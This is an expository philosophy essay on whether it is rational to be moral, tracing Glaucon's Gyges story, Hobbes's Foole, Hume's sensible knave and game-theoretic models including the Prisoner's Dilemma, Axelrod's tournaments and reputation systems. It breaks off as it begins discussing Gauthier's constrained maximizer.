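# Is It Rational to Be Moral? Evolutionary and Rational-Choice Arguments about the Origins of Morality

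## The question and the ideas it needs

One of the oldest questions in philosophy is whether a person has good reason to be moral when it leaves them worse off. Philosophers still discuss it using a story that Glaucon tells Socrates in Book II of *The Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice. Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from the finger of a corpse. He becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting toward the inside of his hand, and reappears when he turns it outward. He arranges to join the messengers going to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

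Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both would soon behave alike. If someone with the ring still refused to take other people's goods, onlookers would privately think him "a most wretched idiot" but praise him aloud, for fear of suffering injustice themselves. Glaucon predicts that everyone would do wrong if there were no risk of exposure, and he also judges that they would be right to, because injustice benefits them more. Some people might stay honest with the ring on, which would make the prediction false, but the judgment would still need an answer.

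Glaucon does not believe the judgment himself. He wants Socrates to refute it, and he makes the refutation as hard as he can. Socrates has classed justice with health and sight, which people want both for themselves and for their results. Glaucon replies that most people class it with medical treatment and money-making, which they put up with only for the results. To find out who is right, he separates being just from seeming just. He asks Socrates to compare an unjust man with a spotless reputation, who enjoys office, wealth and his choice of marriage, with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust and who is racked, blinded and finally impaled. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that parents and poets recommend justice only for the good name and divine favor it brings, and a clever fraud can get both. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue trying to show that the just person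 is still happier. Hobbes later raised the challenge again through a character he called the Foole, as did Hume through his "sensible knave".

### Origin, reason and truth

Glaucon reports a theory of where justice came from and draws a conclusion about whether anyone should be just. According to the theory, people discover that suffering injustice hurts more than committing it helps, so they agree to do neither, and their agreement becomes law. Glaucon infers that people obey only because they lack the power to disobey safely, and that a man with that power would be mad to submit. The theory and the conclusion are different kinds of claim. How people came to have moral dispositions (settled tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations) is a question for history and biology. Whether a person has reason to act on those dispositions is a question about rationality. Whether moral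 claims are true, such as the claim that Gyges did wrong, is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

Writers on evolution easily slide from one question about morality to another, partly because the word "morality" is ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, its empirical sense refers to things people observably do and feel, such as judging how others ought to behave or feeling guilt. Its normative sense refers to how people ought to live. A biologist can explain why people feel guilt without showing how they ought to live, much as a history of how humans came to count does not settle whether a particular sum is right.

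Explaining the capacity for moral judgment does not explain every moral belief. Selection may have favored the capacity because it held groups together, or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence. Either way, people may have reached some of their moral beliefs by thinking, as they reached their beliefs about physics. If all human beings do have equal dignity, people may have come to condemn slavery partly because they grasped this. A biologist who claims to explain that condemnation completely without appealing to that truth has already taken a side in metaethics.

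Deciding when morality began requires a view about what counts as moral. *Questioning origins* (Hufendiek, 2025) compares several evolutionary accounts. The philosopher Patricia Churchland begins with care for kin and friends, Philip Kitcher with rules that correct failures of altruism, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello with partners who came to see one another as equally deserving. Hufendiek argues that Churchland and Kitcher disagree about what counts as moral, not about what happened in prehistory. Using such a history to prove what morality is would therefore be circular, because the history already assumes an answer.

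### What "rational" means, and what it applies to

Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's own preferences, whatever they are. A woman who cares about refugees and gives them half her salary is instrumentally rational. Self-interest is narrower, since self-interested preferences give no weight to other people's welfare. A person with only such preferences would make the same gift only if they got something in return. In an older and more demanding sense, a rational person responds to good reasons. These may include categorical reasons, which apply to people regardless of what they want. If the king's life gave Gyges a categorical reason not to kill him, Gyges acted against reason even though he got everything he wanted.

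Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use the instrumental sense of "rational". So do contractarians, who hold that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree on for mutual advantage. Contractarians assume self-interest because they would have little left to prove if they assumed that people care about one another, and because an argument that persuades people who lack this concern should persuade anyone. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most complete modern version of contractarianism, calls preferences that don't include this concern "non-tuistic".

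The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* cites Donald Hubin's objection to the assumption that bargainers don't care about others. Real people do care about others, so they may be unwilling to keep a bargain designed for people who don't. Allowing for concern for others creates a different problem, which Susan Dimock raised. The more people care about others, the worse the terms they will accept, and most cultures train women from childhood to put others first.

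Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and when they say that morality is rational they usually mean that good reasons support it. A contractarian and a realist who argue over whether it is rational to be moral may therefore be answering different questions. The contractarian asks whether morality serves a person's ends, while the realist asks whether there is reason to be moral even when it does not.

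It also matters whether one is calling an act, a disposition or a rule rational. Suppose someone finds a wallet in an empty street. Keeping it is the act that benefits the finder most. Being reliably honest may also benefit the finder, if other people can tell who is honest and offer such people jobs and loans, but an honest person will sometimes hand back a wallet. Nearly everyone, including the finder, gains from living under a rule that finders return lost property, but this does not show that the finder gains by following it today. Social contract theorists, a wider group than contractarians, differ over what the parties agree on. Hobbes has them surrender rights to a sovereign, Rawls has them choose principles and basic institutions, and Gauthier has them adopt a disposition. Gauthier's argument depends heavily on whether a good reason to have a disposition is also a good reason to perform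 the acts it requires that leave one worse off.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the prisoners and the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general structure, in which each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). With the usual numbers, where higher is better and Ann's payoff comes first, it looks like this:

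| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. Ann doesn't need to know anything about Ben's character. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating gives her 3*p* on average and defecting gives her 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. The difference, 1 + *p*, is positive for every *p*. Ben can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

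The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. It helps that 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0, because otherwise Ann and Ben could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The players don't have to be selfish, because the payoffs can measure anything they care about. Two parents, each devoted entirely to their own child, can face the same dilemma.

Glaucon's story of the compact closely matches the table. He ranks doing injustice without punishment as best (5) and suffering it without redress as worst (0). People who have experienced both prefer an agreement to do neither, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. In ordinary life people meet again and talk about one another, so a defector may suffer for it later. The ring removes that risk, and its wearer gets 5 from people who believe they are dealing with a cooperator.

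### Fitness is not welfare

Biologists use the same game but interpret the payoffs as fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. Individuals inherit a tendency to cooperate or defect instead of choosing what to do. If individuals pair off at random and a share *p* of the population cooperates, the same calculation as Ann's shows that cooperators average 3*p* and defectors 1 + 4*p*, so defectors leave more offspring whatever the mix. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Defection is stable here because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while they get 1. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while they get 3. As defectors spread, the average payoff falls from 3 toward 1, so selection can make every member of a population worse off.

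That result depends heavily on random pairing. Under assortative matching, in which like meets like more often than by chance, cooperators can come out ahead. At the extreme, each type meets only its own kind, so cooperators get 3 and defectors get 1. Ann, however, would still gain by defecting against whichever partner she had already met. Selection can therefore favor a trait even when a self-interested person facing the same payoffs would act against it.

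*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defines inclusive fitness to include an individual's effects on its own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by genetic relatedness. In the simplest case, selection favors helping when *br* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a trait that costs its bearer one offspring and gives a sibling three can spread, since 1.5 is more than 1.

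The Australian redback spider is a starker case. While mating, the male somersaults so that his abdomen lands on the female's fangs, and she eats him. Andrade (1996), in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, found that eaten males copulated for longer and fertilized more eggs than survivors, and that females who had eaten their first mate were more likely to reject later males. The New York Times (2006) reported that eaten males father about twice as many offspring. The behavior is heritable. Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, crossed redbacks with a sister species whose males do not somersault. They watched 104 second-generation males mate, and the results fit inheritance through a single location on the X chromosome.

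The redback's somersault evolved because it raises fitness, even though it gets the spider killed. If a redback could reflect and wanted to go on living, knowing why it had the urge would give it no reason to obey it. Even if spiders have no welfare to lose, humans do, and traits that help them reproduce can harm them too. *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy, in which genes that help reproduction early in life do harm later. So the fact that a disposition evolved does not entail that it is rational for the person who has it. That would follow only if whatever spread the disposition also served what the person wants, which is sometimes false.

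Some evolutionary psychologists would object to this standard of rationality. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, hold that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed for modern goals such as scientific knowledge. That may be fair when judging how well selection built the mind, but it is little help to someone deciding what to do, because the reproductive success of their ancestors gives them a reason to act only if they want descendants. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes instrumental rationality from evolutionary adaptation and urges people to put themselves before their genes.

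Evolution can still bear on what is rational, because selection helped to shape what people want. Someone who has inherited sympathy and a dislike of cheating has instrumental reason to act on those feelings. But someone who has inherited spite has the same kind of reason to act on it, and a Gyges who feels no sympathy is given no reason to act by the sympathy other people feel.

### Contracts and moral truth

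Contractarianism is easily confused with contractualism, a related theory that descends from Kant and whose best-known defenders are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Contractualism also derives moral principles from agreement, but its parties want to justify their conduct to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the difference lies in where fairness comes from. Contractualists require a fair starting point for moral reasons that don't depend on the agreement. Contractarians cannot appeal to such reasons, so they have to argue that self-interested people need a fair starting point if their cooperation is to last. Without one, the stronger party may dictate terms, an outcome Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

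Neither contractarianism nor contractualism usually depends on an actual agreement in the past. Hume pointed out that the consent of ancestors does not bind their descendants, and Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement. Some contractarians reply that the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what practical rationality requires. Contractualists can tell Gyges that he could never justify his conduct to the king, but this will move him only if he cares about justifying himself. Contractarians appeal to his own interest, so the ring is a harder case for them because it lets him do wrong undetected.

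A moral realist can say that Gyges was wrong to murder the king, whatever he wanted and whatever anyone had agreed to. Realists then have to explain how people could know this if, as evolutionary debunkers argue, selection would have produced the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true. Realists also disagree about whether moral truths give people categorical reasons, meaning reasons that don't depend on their desires. Some think they do, so Gyges had a reason not to kill the king. Others think a person's reasons depend on their desires even though right and wrong do not, so Gyges could have acted wrongly without having any reason not to.

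## Hobbes's Foole and the value of a reputation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes took up Glaucon's challenge without the magic ring that made wrongdoing safe. He held that people without a government live in a war of everyone against everyone, and that they escape it by making covenants, agreements in which at least one party promises to do something later. His third law of nature tells people to keep their covenants. In chapter 15 he presents an objection from an opponent he calls the Foole. The name recalls the fourteenth Psalm, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God, and Hobbes's Foole adds that there is no such thing as justice.

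The Foole admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he denies that this gives him any reason to keep his own. He argues that each person has to look after their own survival and contentment, so it is reasonable to keep or break a covenant depending on which benefits them more. His example is an heir who kills his father to take the throne. Others may call that unjust, but the Foole thinks it cannot be against reason, because the most reasonable actions are the ones that best serve a person's ends. Once he is king, the heir can ignore other people's disapproval and power.

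### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes sets aside promises made without assurance that either side will perform, since he does not count them as covenants. His dispute with the Foole is about a person whose partner has already performed, or who lives under a government that can make the partner perform. That person already has what the covenant promised him, or is sure to get it, so he seems only to lose by keeping his own side.

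Hobbes replies that a man who does something he should expect to destroy him acts unwisely even if some accident saves him, much as a man who bets his house on one roll of the dice bets foolishly even if he wins. He adds that nobody can survive alone in a state of war, so everyone depends on a confederation whose members defend one another. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A confederation will admit him only "by the error of them that receive him", and he cannot reasonably count on that error. If the others shut him out, he dies. Hobbes gives the rebellious heir much the same answer. Rebellion sometimes succeeds, but nobody can reasonably expect it to, and a usurper teaches other people how to overthrow him.

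Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, finds two premises in the Foole's argument: that a person could sometimes reasonably believe that breaking a covenant would benefit him, and that breaking it would then be reasonable. Hobbes seems to accept the second premise and reject the first. His reply therefore depends on a claim about the odds that looks too strong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected that breaking a covenant accords with right reason if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough.

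Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, calls this the most compelling objection to the reply, and thinks its force depends on the kind of Foole. A Foole who announces his policy is easy to answer, because people will avoid him. One who keeps it secret is much harder to answer, especially if he has little future to lose. Robson imagines a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract undetected and spend the money on something he finds meaningful, and it is difficult to see what reason Hobbes could give him not to.

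### Kavka, Hampton and Lovett

According to lecture notes hosted by the University of Texas at Austin, Kavka thought that Hobbes's conclusion could be defended if it applied to rules instead of single acts. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, a person may do better to follow a general rule, such as keeping every covenant except when doing so threatens his life, than to trust his own judgment case by case. This is a good argument for people who misjudge their chances, as most people do, but it is weaker for someone who has good evidence that breaking a covenant is safe on a particular occasion.

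Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), explained why people fail to cooperate without a government even though cooperation would benefit them in the long run. Many are shortsighted and take the immediate gain. The others understand the long-term benefits but fear dealing with someone who doesn't. On this account, the Foole's mistake is a failure to look ahead. That may describe many real cheats, but a Foole who looks ahead carefully and still finds an exception has not made that mistake.

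In *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, Lovett (2019) agrees that the reply seems wrong if it means that breaking a promise never pays. He reads it instead as an incomplete argument that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later. For example, a merchant who could make himself unable to default might get loans that lenders would refuse him if he were free to recalculate whether to repay. Corsa also moves the argument away from single acts. Building on work by David Boonin-Vail, he takes Hobbes to mean that it is unreasonable to be an unjust person, because others eventually recognize such a person and treat him terribly.

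These readings make the reply more plausible, but as an argument for binding oneself or being just, whereas the Foole asked about breaking this covenant today. If he has not bound himself, and nobody has yet recognized his character, the advantages of being bound or being just do not obviously give him a reason to keep it. Gauthier uses the idea of a constrained maximizer to try to supply that reason without relying on repeated dealings. Hobbes's own reply does rely on them, and game theory can show how far they give people a reason to keep their covenants.

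### Playing the dilemma again

According to *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, both Kavka and Hampton interpreted Hobbes's state of nature as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben have a probability *w* of playing another round after each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this probability the "shadow of the future" and mentions that people have used it to explain why customers leave better tips in local restaurants. If Ann and Ben always cooperate, each gets 3 in the first round and expects 3*w* from the second, 3*w*² from the third and so on, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9 the total is 30, or an average of ten rounds at 3 each.

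Now suppose that Ben uses permanent retaliation: he cooperates until Ann defects once and then defects for as long as they play. If Ann defects, she gets 5 now and at most 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ 1/2. Ann gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in every later round, so even if she doesn't care about Ben, defecting doesn't benefit her overall as long as she expects at least one later round on average.

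Tit for tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. If Ben plays tit for tat, he will cooperate with Ann whenever she cooperated last time, whatever she did before that, so after any round in which she cooperates she is back where she started. If defecting is ever worthwhile from that position, she should therefore either go on defecting forever or defect, make up for it by cooperating once, and repeat. Defecting forever pays her the same as it does against permanent retaliation, so it is no better than cooperating when *w* ≥ 1/2. Alternating gives her 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *w*²). Cooperation is at least as good if

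3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*²) gives 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* ≥ 2/3. Because Ben takes Ann back after one act of contrition, she can exploit him again, so deterring her requires a longer expected future than if he never forgave her.

Tit for tat has another weakness. Suppose that Ann and Ben both use it and Ann defects once by mistake. Ben retaliates in the next round while she cooperates, then she retaliates against him, and they keep alternating. Ben's total from his first retaliation onward is 5/(1 − *w*²), but he would get 3/(1 − *w*) if he let the mistake pass. By the inequality above, letting it pass is better whenever *w* is more than 2/3. So Ben would do better not to carry out his threat in exactly the conditions where it deters Ann, which is why game theorists say that tit for tat is not "subgame perfect". Permanent retaliation does not have this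 problem, since defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect, but one mistake ends cooperation permanently.

Both thresholds assume that Ann knows how Ben plays. If each of them can choose between permanent retaliation and constant defection, and *w* is 0.9, their expected totals are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Ben retaliates | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann retaliates** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
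| **Ann always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The game is now an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann does better to cooperate if she thinks the chance that Ben is a retaliator is more than 1 in 17, because she gains 16 more from a partnership than from exploiting him once, and loses only 1 if he turns out not to be a retaliator. This version of Hobbes's argument is quite persuasive, but it also shows that the Foole is right to defect where everyone else does.

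The future also has to be open-ended. If Ann and Ben both know that round 200 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Then nothing they do in round 199 can affect round 200, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kavka noticed that this argument seems to require only that everyone knows an upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper and a customer cannot trade more than once a second for a thousand years, so they could apparently reason back from that limit and conclude that they should cheat today.

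The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model with a fixed chance of another round has no upper limit on the number of rounds. The chance could instead fall over time, but then the argument would work only if both players calculated the exact day on which cheating becomes the better choice and were certain that the other had done the same. Real people know far less than this, which helps them cooperate.

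### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds determine when retaliation can support cooperation, but not which strategy a person should use among strangers whose strategies are unknown. To investigate this, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament in 1979. He invited researchers who had worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He received fourteen entries and added a program that moved at random. Every program played exactly 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and the one with the most points won.

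Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. Two players who always cooperated would have earned 600 each, and two who always defected would have earned 200 each. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are not the first to defect. The eighth averaged 472 points, well ahead of the ninth at 401.

Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which drew a field of 63. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, because each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. That makes *w* more than 0.996, far above either threshold. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, retaliating at once, forgiving at once and being easy for other players to understand. He also calculated the results of several hypothetical tournaments with different mixes of opponents,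 and tit for tat came first in all but one.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the first tournament and found that the winner depended on the rules. Tit for tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, because it only defects after the opponent has. Tit for tat would have come last if the prize had gone to the program that won the most matches. They also tried splitting the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while the programs that had originally come second and sixth won 30% and 25%.

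The likely reason is that each of those two programs had beaten tit for tat by 600 to 595, the score from cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. That is enough to win a final between programs that otherwise cooperate. This gives the Foole some support, since the programs that did best in the finals cooperated until they could no longer be punished. Still, the eight nice programs took 99.7% of the victories, so Axelrod's evidence for being nice is much stronger than his evidence for tit for tat.

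The second tournament has also been rerun. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random moves. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A more complex variant by Otto Borufsen, which tries to break out of cycles of revenge and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile, won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program could easily have won.

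Tit for tat also had mostly cooperative opponents. The entrants knew it had won before, and many designed programs to resemble it or work well with it, so the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit for tat lost its lead, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of it. The winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. Knight and colleagues then ran a tournament of 272 programs, including many modern ones, and Borufsen's ranked sixteenth, the highest of the original entries. Most of the leading programs had been developed through automated training. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker programs.

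Other tournaments support the same conclusion. Researchers held new competitions for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one most like his. The economist Ken Binmore has written of a "tit-for-tat bubble" and criticizes Axelrod for using complicated simulations before seeing what theory could do. Axelrod's results show that self-interested players can do well by cooperating with partners who retaliate. But they don't apply to Robson's secret Foole, because every program saw exactly what its opponent had done in the previous round and so none could cheat unnoticed.

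### What repetition cannot decide

Axelrod had theoretical reason not to expect a single best way to play. According to the folk theorem, if the chance of another round in a repeated game is high enough, every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of moves has an equilibrium that produces it, provided each player gets more than 1, the payoff a player can always secure by defecting. Mutual cooperation, at 3 each, is one of infinitely many such outcomes.

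Some of the others are unfair. Suppose that Ben cooperates in every round while Ann alternates between defecting and cooperating, and that any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. Ann averages 4 per round and Ben averages 1.5. If *w* is 0.9, Ben's best time to defect is a round when Ann is due to cooperate. He would get 5 immediately and then 1 per round, a total of 14. Keeping to the pattern gives him 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, a total of about 15.8. Both do better by keeping to the pattern, so Ann has no reason to offer Ben anything fairer.

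Other equilibria are wasteful. Constant defection is an equilibrium whatever the value of *w*, and in others the players cooperate in any given fraction of the rounds. Hobbes wanted to prove that reason requires keeping covenants. The repeated game shows only that keeping them can be reasonable among people who expect it of one another and punish violations. But it can be just as reasonable to submit to an extortionist, so self-interest and repetition alone cannot explain why fair terms are better than unfair ones.

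### Reputation among strangers

Ann and Ben keep meeting, but much of morality concerns how we treat people we may never meet again. Hobbes's reply covers this case, because the confederates who punish the Foole may not be the people he cheated. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others and refuse to help those who have not.

Deciding who deserves a bad reputation is difficult. Early models assumed that observers think well of people who help and badly of people who don't. Under this rule, if Dan cheats someone and Carol then refuses to help Dan, she loses her good reputation for punishing a cheat. The rule can keep out people who always defect, but other strategies can invade. Later researchers looked for better rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa surveyed 4,096 combinations of rules and strategies and found eight that kept cooperation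 both high and stable. These "leading eight" became the standard examples.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) carried out a much larger survey in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. In their model everyone has either a good or a bad reputation. A strategy specifies whether a person cooperates, given their own reputation and their partner's, so there are 16 possible strategies. A norm specifies how observers judge a person, given both players' reputations and actions, so there are 65,536 possible norms. The paper evaluates all 1,048,576 pairs of a strategy and a norm, which it calls moral systems. It also covers stag hunts and snowdrift games as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a snowdrift game the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, as when one of two stranded drivers would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

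A cluster of 1,024 systems was highly cooperative and much more stable than the rest. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. The systems' norms are also "consistent", meaning that when someone's partner follows the system's strategy, observers think well of that person if, and only if, they follow it too. Consistency matters because if observers approve of some deviants as often as they approve of followers, help goes to the wrong people. Only two of the leading eight have consistent norms.

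When errors are very rare, only one strategy is stable in all three kinds of game, and only with a consistent norm. Peña and colleagues call it the contrite discriminator. A player using it treats good and bad partners differently while in good standing, but after falling into bad standing cooperates with everyone until good standing is restored. Contrition is unnecessary in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all of the leading eight are stable. It matters in some snowdrift games because two ordinary discriminators in bad standing defect against each other, and a contrite newcomer who cooperates instead can do better.

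In a stable system, each of the other fifteen strategies earns strictly less than the one in use. The result therefore applies to self-interested people choosing how to behave as well as to natural selection. It gives Hobbes an explanation of how a society of strangers could make cheating unprofitable, but not a moral code that most people would recognize. In one group of consistent systems, people use a strategy that Peña and colleagues call the petulant discriminator, defecting against everyone when they have a bad reputation and regaining respect by doing so. They compare this with honor cultures, in which failing to answer an insult is shameful. These systems are stable in every snowdrift game and stag hunt they studied, but not in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

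The model also assumes that an observer sees every interaction and that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Observers sometimes make mistakes, but nobody can act unobserved. None of the 16 strategies is "cooperate when people can see, defect when they can't", so the survey does not test the policy that a careful Foole would adopt.

### The sensible knave

Hume describes such a person, the "sensible knave," in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that society could not survive without respect for property, and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he thinks that a dishonest act will now and then add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society. The wisest man, he suggests, "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions."

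The repeated game shows when he is right. Suppose that *w* is 0.9, that everyone else cooperates with people of good reputation, and that a known cheat never gets another chance. The knave considers cheating once. He gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Let *q* be the probability that people find out. If they do, he gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, and the expected cost is

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

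If they don't, he carries on as before. So cheating is worthwhile when 2 is greater than 18*q*, or when *q* is less than 1/9. For other values of *w*, the limit on *q* is (1 − *w*)/*w*. At *w* = 1/2 the limit is 1, so even a cheat who is certain to be discovered breaks even. This is the same threshold as for permanent retaliation.

The limit also depends on the prize. If cheating brings in 18 more than honesty would have, it is worthwhile at any risk of discovery short of certainty, and the throne in the Foole's example might well be worth that much. The severity of the punishment matters too. If the knave lives among contrite discriminators, they restore his good name once he has cooperated with someone who defects against him. He then loses only 3 in the next round if he is discovered, or 2.7 after discounting, so cheating is worthwhile whenever *q* is less than about 0.74. Forgiving easily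 lets a community recover from its mistakes, but it also makes cheating worthwhile at much higher risks of discovery.

If the risk of discovery is the same every time, cheating in every round also does better than honesty as long as that risk is below 1/9. With a 5% risk each time and permanent exclusion on discovery, a habitual knave expects a total of about 37.6, compared with 30 for an honest person, even though people find him out in about a third of such careers. Kavka's defense of rules therefore works only for people who misjudge their risks badly enough. The knave should go on trusting his judgment if one in twenty of the occasions that look safe to him is unsafe, but he would do better to be honest every time if one in five is.

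Hume offers three replies. His main one is that dishonesty doesn't attract honest people, because they hate treachery and value peace of mind and a clear conscience more than money. He also says that knaves who mean to cheat moderately and in secret tend to be tempted into overreaching, and then lose their reputation completely. Finally, he thinks that even a successful knave has made a bad bargain, because he has given up a character he could be pleased with for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

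The warning about overreaching is sound, and Robson gives a reason to heed it. Early cheating brings the most guilt, and as the guilt wears off people cheat more often, which makes discovery more likely. But this only gives a knave a reason to be careful, since he can still expect to gain by cheating if he keeps the risk below the limit.

If guilt would lower someone's payoff from cheating by more than 2, they do better by not cheating even when there is no chance of discovery, and they would have reason to leave Gyges' ring alone. But the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to include everything the players care about, so a person with that conscience isn't in one. Hume's appeal to conscience therefore describes people who don't face the knave's choice, and it doesn't apply to the knave, who has no such feelings.

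Hume more or less admits this, saying that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, concludes that Hume has no argument that would move the knave, and that part of his reply is close to a tautology: people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. This did not trouble Hume much, because he thought most people have moral feelings. For politics, he recommended designing institutions as if everyone were a knave, which in the model means raising *q* and the penalties instead of trying to persuade knaves.

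Pigden thinks that Hume was still too optimistic. Hume believed that vice is never in a person's interest, because people shun those who are selfish or unkind. The one possible exception was injustice, which for him mainly concerns property. Pigden finds a better account in Jane Austen's novels, where rank, money and charm protect people from the consequences of treating others badly. In *Persuasion*, for example, Mr Elliot is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful, and does rather well. In an unequal society, a knave can treat his equals and superiors decently while exploiting people who can't damage his reputation.

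Just before he introduces the knave, Hume comes closest to an argument the knave could use. He imagines a man who can shape his own temperament however he likes and must decide which desires would make him happiest. Hume thinks he would choose benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel and to remember, and because other people wish a kind man well but envy a rich or ambitious one. Robert Frank has since argued that moral emotions also benefit people by leading others to trust them. If Hume is right, parents who want their child to be happy have reason to raise the child to be honest, and a knave who could change his character might have reason to do so. But he would have to want a different life, and as long as he remains a knave, he gains by breaking a promise whenever the risk is low enough.

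## Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In Hobbes's and Hume's arguments, other people punish the knave only for what they discover he has done, so he can still gain by cheating undetected. David Gauthier tried to solve this problem by supposing that people can also tell, to some extent, what someone is disposed to do before he does it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that a self-interested person who understood this would become someone who keeps agreements. She would have reason to do so even if she faced only one Prisoner's Dilemma in her life and had no reputation to protect.

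### The egoist's defense

Gauthier once thought that no such argument could succeed. In about 1965 he presented a paper on the conflict between morality and self-interest, and the philosopher Howard Sobel told him that he was talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In "Morality and Advantage" (1967) he concluded that anyone who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one, since advantage could hardly justify accepting a real disadvantage. He quoted this conclusion and added "I was wrong" in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), a lecture he gave at Stanford.

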